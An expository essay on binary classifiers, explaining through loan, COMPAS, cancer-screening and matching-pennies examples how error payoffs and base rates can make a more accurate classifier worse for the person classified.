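# When a More Accurate Classifier Makes the Classified Person Worse Off

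## Classifiers, errors and accuracy

A classifier is a rule, usually an algorithm, that uses data about a person to make one of two decisions, such as whether to grant or refuse a loan. Classifiers are common in lending and hiring, and *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2018) describes their spread into pretrial detention, child maltreatment screening, public health and welfare eligibility. Every classifier in use makes mistakes. The people who build classifiers try to make them more accurate, and the people being classified often want that too, but some of them benefit from the mistakes and are worse off when the classifier improves.

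Suppose a woman applies for a small loan from a lender that has always judged applicants by income. Her income is high enough to qualify, but the lender has just started checking bank records too, and it refuses her because hers show overdrafts and missed bills. If the records are a good guide and she really would have stopped paying, the new test is better because it avoids a mistake the old one would have made about her. But we can't tell from the test's greater accuracy whether the refusal leaves her worse off. She may well be worse off if the money would have fixed the car that gets her to work, but better off if a default would have wrecked her credit for years.

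### Four outcomes

Every classified person has a true class, which the classifier is meant to identify. For a loan, the true class is 1 (positive) if the applicant would repay and 0 (negative) if they would default. The decision is also either positive (grant) or negative (refuse), so there are four possible outcomes. The counts below are for 100 invented applicants under the lender's old income rule.

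| | Lender grants the loan (positive decision) | Lender refuses (negative decision) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would repay (truly positive) | True positive: 78 | False negative: 2 | 80 |
| Would default (truly negative) | False positive: 12 | True negative: 8 | 20 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

The base rate, written π, is the share of people who are truly positive, here 80 out of 100, or 0.8. Accuracy is the share of all decisions that match the true class, here 78 + 8 out of 100, or 86%. The false negative rate is the share of truly positive people whom the rule classifies as negative, here 2 out of 80, or 2.5%. The false positive rate is the share of truly negative people whom it classifies as positive, here 12 out of 20, or 60%.

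The denominators are easy to get wrong. Twelve false positives are 12% of all applicants and 13% of the people who get loans, but the false positive rate is 60%, because only 20 people could have been false positives.

Accuracy follows from the other three numbers. A share π of people are truly positive, and the false negative rate tells how many of those decisions go wrong. The remaining 1 − π are truly negative, and there the false positive rate does the same job. Add up the two kinds of error and subtract from one:

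accuracy = 1 − [π × false negative rate + (1 − π) × false positive rate]

For the income rule, accuracy is 1 − [0.8 × 0.025 + 0.2 × 0.6] = 1 − [0.02 + 0.12] = 0.86, as before. Grunau and Linn (2018), in *Detection and Diagnostic Overall Accuracy Measures of Medical Tests*, give the same identity in medical terms, where "sensitivity" is one minus the false negative rate and "specificity" is one minus the false positive rate.

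Accuracy depends partly on the population, because the base rate sets the weights. Grunau and Linn discuss an exercise test for coronary disease that detects about 60% of the sick and clears about 91% of the healthy. The test is right 89% of the time when 5% of the patients tested have the disease, but only 63% of the time when 90% have it. Similarly, the lender in the earlier example would be 80% accurate if it granted every application without reviewing any.

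The formula also shows how two equally accurate rules can treat people quite differently. Suppose the lender still uses income but raises the cutoff. It then approves fewer people who would default, but also fewer who would repay. The table compares this stricter rule with the old one and with the rule that uses bank records (all the numbers are invented).

| Rule | Loans to the 80 who would repay | Loans to the 20 who would default | Acceptance rate | Accuracy |
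|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 78 | 12 | 90% | 86% |
| Higher income bar | 72 | 6 | 78% | 86% |
| Bank records | 79 | 5 | 84% | 94% |

The acceptance rate is the share of people who receive the positive decision. Raising the income bar removes six false positives and adds six false negatives, so accuracy (the last column) stays the same. But twelve people who would have had a loan no longer get one, and six of them would have paid it back.

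### "Positive" does not mean "good"

Most loan applicants want the positive decision, but in court it is usually the one defendants want to avoid. A typical pretrial tool predicts whether police will arrest a defendant again, so a new arrest is the positive class and detention is the positive decision. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), which presents a method for evaluating such tools, uses this convention. It treats the undesired outcome as positive, so a false negative occurs when the judge releases someone who then has that outcome.

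The favourable decision is the one a person would choose if the truth about them did not matter. For a loan applicant it is the positive decision, so an error in their favour is a false positive. For a defendant it is the negative decision, so an error in their favour is a false negative. People who carry "false positive" over from one field to the other can easily get the sign wrong and think that a borrower who was given a loan by mistake was harmed by the error.

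A favourable decision is also not necessarily a beneficial one. Mitchell and colleagues treat release from detention and admission to college as decisions that people prefer whatever the truth about them, but note that a loan to someone unable to repay could damage that person's credit score. The difference between favourable and beneficial is even greater in medicine. Diagnosis aside, hardly anyone would choose surgery, so the favourable decision is "no treatment", but a patient with a tumour who gets that decision by mistake does not benefit from it.

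### Whose errors?

The decision-maker (the lender, court, doctor or agency that uses the classifier) has its own aims. A bank may want profit, and a court may want to hold fewer people before trial while keeping the public safe. Neither aim is the same as the welfare of the person being classified, though a good doctor's aim comes close to the patient's welfare.

The person being classified and the decision-maker want different statistics. Patty and Penn (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination*, use hiring as their example. A qualified applicant may care most about the probability that a qualified applicant is hired, while the firm may care most about the probability that someone it has hired is qualified. The first probability is calculated among people who share a true class, and the second among people who received the same decision. Mitchell and colleagues likewise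 match error rates to the viewpoint of the people being evaluated, and measures calculated among people who received the same decision to the viewpoint of the decision-maker.

Under the lender's old income rule, an applicant who would repay has a 97.5% chance of getting a loan, and 87% of loans are repaid. With the higher threshold, that applicant's chance drops to 90%, and 92% of loans are repaid. Accuracy is 86% under both rules. A lender that loses a lot on each default will choose the higher threshold, which will make creditworthy applicants worse off.

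Criminal justice involves more than two parties. *Value Cards* (2020), a toolkit for teaching students about the social effects of machine learning, assigns roles in a debate about a classifier that predicts reoffending. The defendant worries about being falsely predicted to reoffend and wants a lower false positive rate, while community members worry about safety and want a lower false negative rate. The defendant's role describes someone who will not reoffend, but a defendant who will reoffend benefits from false negatives, because those errors let them go home.

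One way to evaluate a classifier is to assign a value to each of the four outcomes and add up the values. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* assigns a loss to each cell of the table. These losses depend on whose interests they measure, since a false positive that costs the lender the whole loan may be worth a good deal to the borrower. For the classified person, the relevant values are their own error payoffs, meaning what they gain or lose from each kind of error compared with a correct decision. These payoffs can also differ from person to person. Mitchell and colleagues note that standard evaluations count every wrongful refusal of a loan as equally harmful, although refusing someone money for an education will probably change their life more than refusing a similar sum for a vacation home.

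### Before, between and after

Whether a new classifier is good for someone also depends on when one asks. There are three moments, and economists have names for them.

*Ex ante* means before the person's true class is known. The loan applicant has no idea whether her job will last, so as far as she can tell she is a random draw from the 100. Her chance of a loan is 90% under the income rule and 84% under the bank-records rule. If she wants the loan whether or not her job lasts, she prefers the income rule, even though the bank-records rule is more accurate, with fewer errors of both kinds.

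At the *interim* stage, she knows her true class but not yet the decision. If she knows she would repay, the bank-records rule raises her chance of getting the loan from 97.5% to just under 99%, so she mildly favours it. If she knows she would default, the rule cuts her chance from 60% to 25%, so she has a strong reason to oppose it, still assuming she wants the money regardless.

*Ex post* means after the decision. She has the loan or she does not, and the only comparison left is between what she got and what the other rule would have given her.

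The ex ante figure is the average of the interim figures, weighted by the base rate: 0.8 × 98.75% + 0.2 × 25% = 84%. *Persuasion and Welfare* (2021) derives ex ante welfare in the same way, from each type's welfare and share of the population. Holmstrom and Myerson made the point that the moment of evaluation matters decades earlier, in *Efficient and Durable Decision Rules with Incomplete Information* (1983). They compared six concepts of efficiency, which differ partly in the stage at which welfare is evaluated, and gave an example of an efficient rule that everyone concerned might nonetheless reject.

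The ex ante view is well suited to choosing between rules, because a lender adopts a rule before anyone applies, and many applicants could not say which class they belong to. The ex post view is a poor guide to which rule to adopt, because any rule that ever errs leaves somebody with a grievance. The interim view is awkward because it divides people by class, and an average over both classes is no comfort to someone who already knows which one they are in.

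### The COMPAS dispute

Arguments over which errors matter became a public dispute in 2016. COMPAS, a commercial tool made by Northpointe, scores defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. The investigative newsroom ProPublica obtained scores from Broward County, Florida, where officials used them mainly to decide whom to release before trial. ProPublica followed 7,214 defendants for two years. A positive here is a new arrest, and a positive prediction is any score above "low".

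The full counts in ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* show similar accuracy for white defendants (67%) and Black defendants (64%), but very different errors. Among people with no new arrest, COMPAS had rated 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants as higher risk. These false positives are the errors that hurt defendants in bail hearings. Among people with a new arrest, it had rated 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants as low risk, which are false negatives. Per 100 Black defendants, there were about 22 false positives and 14 false negatives, compared with about 14 and 19 per 100 white defendants.

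Northpointe replied from the perspective of the official using the score. Among defendants whom COMPAS had rated higher risk, similar shares of Black and white defendants were arrested again (63% and 59%, by ProPublica's count). *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that both parties were right and were measuring different things. When base rates differ between groups, no imperfect classifier can equalise both measures.

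*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found a mistake in ProPublica's dataset that had raised the two-year base rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting it barely changes the error rates. It also barely changes accuracy, because the two error rates for all defendants together were close (32% and 37%), so shifting weight from one to the other makes little difference. A more serious worry is that arrests are an imperfect measure of crime. If police arrest one group more readily for the same conduct, that group's base rate will look higher than it is. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) goes further and argues that no evidence supports the presumption that Black people commit crimes at a significantly higher rate.

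Both camps counted errors, but neither considered how much an error matters to the defendant. Patty and Penn (2023) started from this omission in *Algorithmic Fairness with Feedback*. They showed that the usual statistical measures of fairness are, in theory, disconnected from fairness judged by people's welfare. They also derived the conditions under which two welfare-based notions of fairness coincide with the two statistical ones from the COMPAS dispute, equal error rates (ProPublica's) and equal predictive value (Northpointe's).

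## How two payoffs decide whether accuracy helps

In a short example in their 2023 paper, Patty and Penn measure one person's welfare with a formula that combines a classifier's error rates with two payoffs, one for each kind of error. Whether a more accurate classifier helps that person depends on the signs of the payoffs and, more than Patty and Penn suggest, on their sizes.

### From four payoffs to two

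The example assigns a payoff to each of the four outcomes. A truly positive person gets α from a correct decision and α + λ from a false negative. A truly negative person gets t from a correct decision and t + γ from a false positive. The error payoffs, λ and γ, can each be positive or negative.

Two hypothetical loan applicants both need money to fix a car. One already has poor credit, so a default would do her little further harm. The other has good credit, and a default would ruin it. Their payoffs are in arbitrary units.

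| Outcome | Payoff | Applicant with poor credit | Applicant with good credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would repay, gets the loan | α | 5 | 5 |
| Would repay, gets a refusal | α + λ | 0 | 0 |
| Would default, gets the loan | t + γ | 2 | −3 |
| Would default, gets a refusal | t | 0 | 0 |

For both women λ is −5, because a mistaken refusal denies them a loan worth 5. But γ is 2 for the applicant with poor credit, who would rather have the money even if she is going to default, and −3 for the applicant with good credit.

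Neither of them knows yet whether she would repay. Each has a chance π of being truly positive, in which case she gets α, plus λ if the classifier makes a mistake about her. Otherwise she gets t, plus γ if it makes a mistake. Her expected payoff is therefore:

π × [α + λ × false negative rate] + (1 − π) × [t + γ × false positive rate]

A perfect classifier has error rates of zero, so it would give her π × α + (1 − π) × t. This amount is the same whichever classifier the lender picks. Patty and Penn subtract it, which leaves:

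**expected payoff = π × λ × false negative rate + (1 − π) × γ × false positive rate**

From here on, "payoff" means this quantity, the distance from what a perfect classifier would give. A perfect classifier scores 0 by construction. An imperfect one scores below 0 if errors hurt the person, but nothing stops it from scoring above 0 if one of the error payoffs is positive. (Patty and Penn use the word "rate" in one of their tables for shares of the whole population. The formula needs the rates within each true class.)

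Here is what the lender's three rules from the earlier example are worth to the two women.

| Rule | Accuracy | False negatives per 100 | False positives per 100 | Payoff with poor credit | Payoff with good credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 86% | 2 | 12 | 0.14 | −0.46 |
| Higher income bar | 86% | 8 | 6 | −0.28 | −0.58 |
| Bank records | 94% | 1 | 5 | 0.05 | −0.20 |

The bank-records rule is the best of the three for the woman with good credit. The woman with poor credit does best under the old income rule, and both of these rules are better for her than a perfect one. The higher income bar is the worst rule for both women, although it is exactly as accurate as the old income rule.

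The subtraction limits what the formula can do. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, warns against cost tables whose entries are measured from different baselines, and error payoffs are measured from α for one error and t for the other. Elkan's example is a dataset of German loan applicants, whose published cost table assigns the bank a cost of 5 for lending to someone who defaults, 1 for refusing someone who would repay, and 0 for a correct decision. By that table, a bank with one customer of each of the four kinds has a cost of 6, and a bank with four customers who all borrow and repay has a cost of 0. In money, the first bank loses 4 and the second gains 4, a difference of 8 rather than 6.

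The subtraction removed the missing 2. A perfect classifier would have earned the first bank 2, because it had two good customers, and the second bank 4. Error payoffs therefore rank classifiers correctly for a fixed group of people, but not when the number of truly positive people changes. That number can change when people choose their true class in response to the classifier, as they do in Penn and Patty's *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026). The sum must then include α and t again.

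### When both errors matter equally

Suppose λ and γ have the same size, say 1, so that only their signs can differ. Patty and Penn's Proposition 1 covers the possibilities:

- If both are negative, a more accurate classifier makes the person better off.
- If both are positive, a more accurate classifier makes the person worse off.
- If one is negative and the other positive, accuracy alone does not settle the matter.

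Their one-line proof can be expanded as follows. With λ = γ = −1, the payoff is minus the sum of π × false negative rate and (1 − π) × false positive rate. That sum is the share of all decisions that are wrong, or 1 − accuracy, so the payoff is accuracy − 1 and rises with accuracy. With λ = γ = 1, the sign flips, so the payoff is 1 − accuracy and falls as accuracy rises.

With λ = −1 and γ = 1, the payoff is the share of people who are false positives minus the share who are false negatives. Accuracy determines the sum of those two shares but not their difference, so the payoff is, in Patty and Penn's words, "not measurable with respect to accuracy alone". To complete the proof, we need two classifiers with the same accuracy but different payoffs. The table below has several, assuming that half the population is truly positive (π = 0.5).

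| Classifier | False negative rate | False positive rate | Accuracy | Payoff if both errors hurt (λ = −1, γ = −1) | Payoff if both errors help (λ = 1, γ = 1) | Payoff if the person wants a positive decision regardless (λ = −1, γ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 | −0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| New, balanced | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| New, strict | 0.2 | 0 | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
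| New, lenient | 0 | 0.2 | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Replacing the old classifier with any of the new ones raises accuracy from 0.7 to 0.9. With each new classifier, a person gains 0.2 if both kinds of error hurt them and loses 0.2 if both help them. A person who wants a positive decision whether or not it is correct gains from the lenient classifier, loses from the strict one, and is indifferent to the balanced one.

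Accuracy limits how much that last person can gain or lose. If a share e of decisions are wrong, her payoff must be between −e and e, so at 0.9 accuracy it is between −0.1 and 0.1. As accuracy approaches 1, her payoff approaches 0, so she gains if it started below 0 and loses if it started above.

Her payoff also has a simpler form. The acceptance rate equals the base rate, minus the share of people the classifier misses, plus the share it lets in by mistake:

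acceptance rate = π − π × false negative rate + (1 − π) × false positive rate

The last two terms are her payoff when λ = −1 and γ = 1, so **her payoff equals the acceptance rate minus the base rate**. A perfect classifier accepts exactly the people who are truly positive, so she is better off under any classifier that accepts more people. A loan applicant with these payoffs gets 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10 under the income rule, 0.04 under the bank-records rule and −0.02 under the higher income bar.

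In *Fairness vs Performance*, Wilms and Heitz (2026) derive the acceptance rate from the other direction, starting with separate payoff tables for the decision-maker and the person being judged. If the person's table assigns 1 to every positive decision and 0 to every negative one, whatever the truth, the person's expected payoff is the acceptance rate. They have no base rate to subtract because their table retains α and t.

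For a defendant, who wants the negative decision, the signs swap (λ = 1, γ = −1) and the payoff is the base rate minus the share of people who get a positive decision. ProPublica's counts for COMPAS give about 14 false negatives and 22 false positives per 100 Black defendants, so a Black defendant who did not know which class he was in had a payoff of about −0.08. For white defendants, the corresponding counts are about 19 and 14, for a payoff of about +0.05. This calculation treats the score as the judge's decision, which it was not, and gives a wrongful detention and a lucky release equal and opposite payoffs. On these assumptions, a perfect classifier, whose payoff is 0, would be better than COMPAS for the Black defendant and worse for the white defendant, even though COMPAS is similarly accurate for both groups.

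### Who has which payoffs?

Most evaluations implicitly treat both errors as equally harmful to the person being classified. For *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) used a language model to go through 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences. Accuracy was the most common measure at two of them, the machine-learning conference ICML and the fairness conference FAccT, where more than half the papers used it.

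Flores and colleagues also measure losses relative to a perfect classifier. In their model, acting on a positive prediction (treating a patient, for instance) carries a loss of c, and failing to act on an actual positive carries a loss of 1. A false positive therefore has a loss of c. A false negative has a loss of 1 but avoids the loss of c from treatment, for a net loss of 1 − c. In the notation used here, γ = −c and λ = −(1 − c). They prove that accuracy tracks this loss when c is one half, a case they regard as unrealistic for most purposes. Since c lies between 0 and 1, their model also cannot represent a person who benefits from an error.

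That exclusion makes sense for a decision-maker. Elkan calls a cost table reasonable only if a false positive costs more than a true negative and a false negative costs more than a true positive. If only one of these conditions fails, the best policy is to give everyone the same label. For instance, if false positives are no worse than true negatives, the decision-maker might as well label everyone positive. If both fail, a case Elkan leaves "for the reader to analyze", the best classifier would mislabel everyone.

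No bank would want such a classifier, but a classified person logically could. Wilms and Heitz require the decision-maker to prefer correct decisions but put "no consistency conditions" on the payoffs of the person being judged. A loan applicant who wants the money whether or not she can repay it fails one of the two conditions in Elkan's test, and the best policy for her is to grant every application. People who gain from both kinds of error are harder to imagine, but they exist.

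A classifier that is always wrong can be as useful as a perfect one to someone who knows this and can do the opposite of what it suggests. Doswell and Brooks, in *Budget Cutting and the Value of Weather Services*, give the example of a weather service that forecasts rain on every dry day and sun on every wet one. A farmer who noticed the pattern could use the forecasts very well, but a loan applicant can't act on the opposite of a classifier's output, because the lender makes the decision.

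### When one error matters more

A more accurate classifier can harm someone who dislikes both kinds of error if the two error payoffs differ in size. In a footnote, Patty and Penn say they make the payoffs equal in size "merely for expositional simplicity", but the assumption also rules out this case.

Suppose 10% of people have a disease (π = 0.1). For a patient, a missed diagnosis is ten times as bad as needless treatment, so λ = −10 and γ = −1. A clinic replaces its test with a new one that has a higher false negative rate (0.3 instead of 0.1) and a lower false positive rate (0.1 instead of 0.2). These are the results for 1,000 people, 100 of whom are ill:

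| | Missed cases | Needless treatments | All errors | Accuracy | Payoff per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old test | 10 | 180 | 190 | 0.81 | −0.28 |
| New test | 30 | 90 | 120 | 0.88 | −0.39 |

The new test makes 70 fewer errors. It avoids 90 needless treatments but misses 20 more sick people, and each missed case counts as much as ten needless treatments, so total harm goes up by 110 units. Someone who thought a missed case was only four times as bad as a needless treatment would prefer the new test. The two tests do equal harm when a missed case is 4.5 times as bad (90 / 20).

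Meteorologists have long known about this problem. Doswell and Brooks, crediting Murphy and Ehrendorfer (1987), point out that a weather service can detect more storms by forecasting storms more often. Accuracy measured by detection then goes up, but the forecasts become less valuable to a user who suffers from false alarms. In the clinic, the share of correct decisions itself went up, so that result can't be dismissed on the grounds that detection is a poor measure of accuracy.

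The first two parts of the proposition still hold with unequal payoffs if the new classifier lowers both error rates, or lowers one and leaves the other unchanged. Anyone harmed by both errors then gains, even if one error is much worse than the other, and anyone who benefits from both loses. These results can fail when one rate rises as the other falls, which happens whenever someone moves the cutoff on an existing score.

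A large enough gain in accuracy is also sure to help people who dislike both errors. If a patient minds a missed case ten times as much as a false alarm, we can count the losses as 10 and 1. An old test that was wrong about 19% of people then had an average loss of at least 0.19 per person. A new test that is wrong about less than 1.9% has an average loss below 0.19, even if every error is a missed case. For this patient, cutting the number of errors to less than a tenth is therefore always an improvement. Whether a smaller reduction helps depends on which errors remain.

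If the error payoffs λ and γ have opposite signs, accuracy doesn't determine the total payoff, whatever their sizes. It does so only when λ and γ are equal. Otherwise, replacing one false positive with one false negative changes the total payoff but leaves accuracy the same.

Differences between people cause a similar problem even if each person minds the two errors equally. In *Welfare-Optimal Classification with Accuracy Auctions*, Sadi, Saig and Rosenfeld (2026) assume that everyone gains from a correct prediction, but some more than others. In the notation used here, λ and γ are equal and negative for each person, the case most favourable to accuracy. They show that the most accurate classifier can still be arbitrarily bad for total welfare.

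A more accurate classifier can produce a smaller total gain. Suppose one woman in a group of 100 people gains 1,000 from a correct prediction and the others gain 1 each. A classifier that is wrong only about her is 99% accurate and produces a total gain of 99. One that is right about her and wrong about 49 of the others is 51% accurate and produces 1,050. This doesn't conflict with Proposition 1, which is about a person who faces the same error rates as everyone else. The woman with 1,000 at stake would also like accuracy, but in her own prediction, which changes overall accuracy by only one percentage point.

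### Lines of equal payoff

The formula gives a test for any change in the two error rates, whatever the payoffs. The person gains if

π × λ × (change in false negative rate) + (1 − π) × γ × (change in false positive rate) > 0

For the clinic's patient, this is 0.1 × (−10) × 0.2 + 0.9 × (−1) × (−0.1) = −0.2 + 0.09 = −0.11, which is the drop from −0.28 to −0.39.

The test is easier to picture on a graph with the false positive rate along the bottom and the false negative rate up the side, where each classifier is a point. A perfect classifier is in the bottom left corner, a lender that grants every loan is in the bottom right, and one that refuses every loan is in the top left. Because the payoff is a weighted sum of the two rates, classifiers that give a person the same payoff lie on a straight line.

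The grid below shows a small part of this graph for someone who wants a positive decision regardless (λ = −1, γ = 1), with π = 0.5. Each cell contains her payoff.

| | False positive rate 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **False negative rate 0.3** | −0.15 | −0.10 | −0.05 | 0 |
| **0.2** | −0.10 | −0.05 | 0 | 0.05 |
| **0.1** | −0.05 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| **0** | 0 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 |

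Her lines of equal payoff run from bottom left to top right. Her payoff is zero along the line that starts at the perfect classifier and passes through the balanced one (0.1, 0.1) and the old one (0.3, 0.3), so she has no preference among these three classifiers. Lines of equal accuracy run from top left to bottom right. The strict, balanced and lenient classifiers all lie on one of these, and her payoff rises from −0.10 to 0.10 along it.

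In general, a line of equal payoff has this slope:

slope = −[(1 − π) × γ] / [π × λ]

A line of equal accuracy has slope −(1 − π) / π, which is the slope of a line of equal payoff when λ = γ. Lines of equal payoff also slope downwards when the two error payoffs have the same sign, though they may be steeper or shallower than accuracy lines, and they slope upwards when the signs are opposite.

For the clinic's patient, the lines of equal payoff have a slope of −0.9 and the lines of equal accuracy a slope of −9. The new test lowers the false positive rate by 0.1 and raises the false negative rate by 0.2. Accuracy would fall only if the false negative rate rose by more than 0.9, but the patient is worse off if it rises by more than 0.09. The new test is therefore more accurate but worse for the patient. The same is true for any rise between those two limits, and the further apart λ and γ are,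 the wider that range is.

Provost and Fawcett, in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, use the same construction to choose between classifiers when costs are uncertain. They call the lines "iso-performance lines" and put the true positive rate on the vertical axis, so their graph is this one flipped vertically. In their example, negatives outnumber positives five to one. The lines have a slope of 5 if the two errors cost the same and 1/5 if a false negative costs 25 times as much as a false positive, and a different classifier is best in each case. Their lines always slope the same way because they assume that every error has a cost, and lines slope the other way only when an error can benefit somebody.

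The base rate can matter as much as the payoffs. Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, considers a hazard such as frost that occurs on one day in 30. An unprotected frost costs 1 and protection costs 0.1, so a missed frost is a net loss of 0.9 and a false alarm a loss of 0.1. A miss is nine times as bad, but there are 29 days without frost for every day with one. Over 30 days, the expected loss from errors is therefore 0.9 × false negative rate + 2.9 × false positive rate. Raising the false positive rate by one percentage point adds about three times as much loss as raising the false negative rate by one point.

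Stephenson also gives a reason not to rely on expected payoffs alone. Someone who faces the same classifier repeatedly may worry more about a bad run than about the average. For one forecasting system, a false positive rate of 0.08 minimizes the expected loss, but a rate of 0.23 minimizes the risk of a very large total loss, because the extra false alarms add small, steady losses but protect against the occasional disaster. For a person whom a court or lender judges once, λ and γ can already include any dislike of risk, so the straight lines are good enough.

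### People who know their true class

The formula so far applies to a person drawn at random from the population. Someone who already knows her true class faces only one kind of error. Her payoff is λ × false negative rate if she is truly positive and γ × false positive rate if she is truly negative, and neither depends on the base rate. On the graph, lines of equal payoff are therefore horizontal for people who are truly positive and vertical for people who are truly negative.

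This changes the verdict on the balanced classifier, which, like the old one, gave the person who wanted a positive decision a payoff of 0. If she knows that she is truly positive, the new classifier raises her payoff from −0.3 to −0.1. If she knows that she is truly negative, it lowers her payoff from 0.3 to 0.1. She was indifferent beforehand because she was equally likely to gain or lose 0.2. At the clinic, the new test lowers sick patients' payoff from −1 to −3 and raises healthy patients' payoff from −0.2 to −0.1. The nine in ten who are healthy would therefore be right to welcome the test, even though it is worse for the average patient.

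Most people know something about their true class without being certain. A loan applicant who is fairly sure she would repay can replace π in the formula with her own probability, provided that what she knows about herself doesn't also affect how likely the lender is to misjudge her. Suppose she wants the loan regardless, with λ = −1 and γ = 1. Switching from the income rule to the bank-records rule lowers her chance of a mistaken refusal by 1.25 percentage points if she would repay, and her chance of a mistaken loan by 35 points if she would default. She gains from the switch only if she is more than 96.6% sure that she would repay. At 95%, she is still slightly better off with the less accurate income rule.

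## When people want to be misclassified

The signs of λ and γ depend on what the decision does to the person. If the best decision for the person depends on the truth, both errors hurt them. If one decision is better for them whatever the truth, one error hurts and the other helps. If somebody else will use a correct decision against them, both errors help.

| Person | Positive decision | False negative (λ) | False positive (γ) | Reason |
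|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient with a curable disease | Treatment | Hurts | Hurts | Treatment helps only the sick |
| College applicant | Admission | Hurts | Helps | A place is worth having either way |
| Defendant | Detention | Helps | Hurts | Freedom is worth having either way |
| General planning an attack | Enemy defends the north | Helps | Helps | A correct guess blocks the attack |
| Borrower whom a default would ruin | Loan | Hurts | Hurts | The loan helps only if she repays |
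| Patient with a harmless tumour | Treatment | Helps | Hurts | Treatment does only harm |

In the last two rows, the sign that seems obvious is wrong. The borrower is like the patient with a curable disease, and the patient with a harmless tumour is like the defendant.

### How many false alarms is one cancer worth?

Patients want their doctor to find bowel cancer if they have it and to spare them an invasive examination if they don't. *Patients' & Healthcare Professionals' Values Regarding True- & False-Positive Diagnosis* (Boone, Mallett and colleagues, 2013) reports a discrete choice experiment on how 75 patients and 50 healthcare professionals weigh a missed cancer against an unnecessary examination. Participants in such an experiment choose repeatedly between two options, and their choices show how much of one feature they will give up for another.

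Participants chose between two versions of a CT scan of the bowel. The standard scan found 85% of cancers and cleared 95% of people without cancer. The enhanced scan found 95% of cancers. Because only 0.2% of the people screened have cancer, that means one more cancer found for every 5,000 people. But the share of people without cancer that the enhanced scan cleared fell from 95% in the easiest question to 10% in the hardest. Each false positive meant an unnecessary colonoscopy, and the researchers told participants that one colonoscopy in 500 perforates the bowel.

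The median patient accepted 4,250 extra false positives to detect one extra cancer, and the median professional accepted 1,250. The experiment tested no number above 4,250, and 27 of the 72 patients in the analysis still chose the enhanced scan at that number.

For the median patient, then, λ is about 4,250 times as large as γ. The standard scan classifies about 95% of people correctly, and the enhanced scan, at this patient's limit, classifies about 10% correctly. Accuracy is an almost useless guide to what such a patient wants, even though both kinds of error harm the patient.

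The patients may well not have understood what they were accepting. If one colonoscopy in 500 perforates the bowel, 4,250 extra colonoscopies would cause eight or nine perforations to find one cancer, which doctors might not be able to cure. Patients who refused to trade were older than the others and had left school earlier. After seeing extra slides about the harms, 16 of 47 participants who had refused changed their minds. The choices were also hypothetical.

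The evidence that people prefer false positives to missed cancers is much stronger than the evidence on how many they would accept. The professionals knew the harms and still accepted 1,250 false positives, and Boone and colleagues cite an earlier survey in which women would accept 500 false-positive mammograms to avoid one missed cancer. *A Review of Studies Examining Stated Preferences for Cancer Screening* also found that people tend to prefer false positives to false negatives. Doctors may not realise how strongly their patients feel. The review mentions a study of bowel cancer screening in which physicians often predicted that patients would prefer no screening when the patients wanted it.

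The ratio also depends on the disease. When the scan was looking for polyps, which are growths that may or may not turn into cancer, the same patients accepted only 22 extra false positives per extra polyp, and the professionals 6. (These published figures are somewhat too high, because they count false positives as if none of the 5,000 people had polyps. A quarter of them did, which brings the figures down to 16.5 and 4.5.)

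### When one decision is always better

A college applicant usually wants a place whether or not she would do well there, but it may be worth more to her if she would. Suppose it is worth 10 to a student who would graduate and 4 to one who would drop out after a year. Then λ is −10 and γ is 4. She still welcomes a mistaken admission and fears a mistaken rejection, but she is better off overall only if mistaken admissions increase by more than 2.5 times as much as mistaken rejections.

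A defendant has the opposite signs. Patty and Penn give the example of someone who really is likely to reoffend and would prefer a false low-risk score. (Whether a court should give any weight to that wish is a separate question.)

*Protecting the Protected Group* (Ben-Porat, Sandomirskiy and Tennenholtz, 2019) shows that two popular measures of fairness implicitly assume a sign pattern. *Demographic parity* requires a lender to accept the same share of applicants from each group. A regulator who wanted groups to be equally well off would choose it if they assumed that a loan is worth the same to everybody, including people who would default. *Equal opportunity* requires only that applicants who would repay have the same chance of a loan in each group. It corresponds to assuming that a loan is worth nothing to someone who would default, so that γ is zero. Neither measure allows for a loan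 that makes the borrower worse off.

### Contests

In the game of matching pennies, two players each put down a coin, showing heads or tails. One player, the matcher, wins a penny from the other if the coins match and pays a penny if they differ. The matcher is like a classifier, since he does best when his choice equals his opponent's, and his opponent gains from his every mistake.

The opponent loses a penny when the matcher guesses correctly and wins a penny when the guess is wrong, so λ and γ are both 2. Her average winnings per round, in pennies, are 1 − 2 × accuracy. She breaks even against a matcher who is right half the time, loses an average of 0.4 pennies a round to one who is right 70% of the time, and loses every round to one who is always right. Neither "heads" nor "tails" is a favourable decision in itself, because she gains from a guess only when it is wrong.

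She can protect herself by tossing the coin, because nobody can predict a fair toss more than half the time. But that doesn't work against a matcher who glimpses the coin before he chooses. The classifiers in Patty and Penn's model have this advantage because they receive an imperfect signal of what a person did before they classify her. If the signal is good enough, being unpredictable doesn't help her.

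Patty and Penn mention military conflict as a case in which someone wants others to misread their action. Suppose a general will attack in either the north or the south, and the defender uses satellite images to predict which and sends troops there. The general does better if the defender predicts wrongly. If the northern road leads to the capital, a surprise there may be worth five times as much to him as a surprise in the south. He could then gain from a classifier that is more accurate overall but misses more attacks in the north.

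They also mention moral hazard, which fits less well. Moral hazard arises when someone takes an action that another party pays for but cannot see. In the textbook case, an insured driver can be careless at the insurer's expense. Careless and careful drivers both want the insurer to think they are careful, so they have the same preferences as the college applicant.

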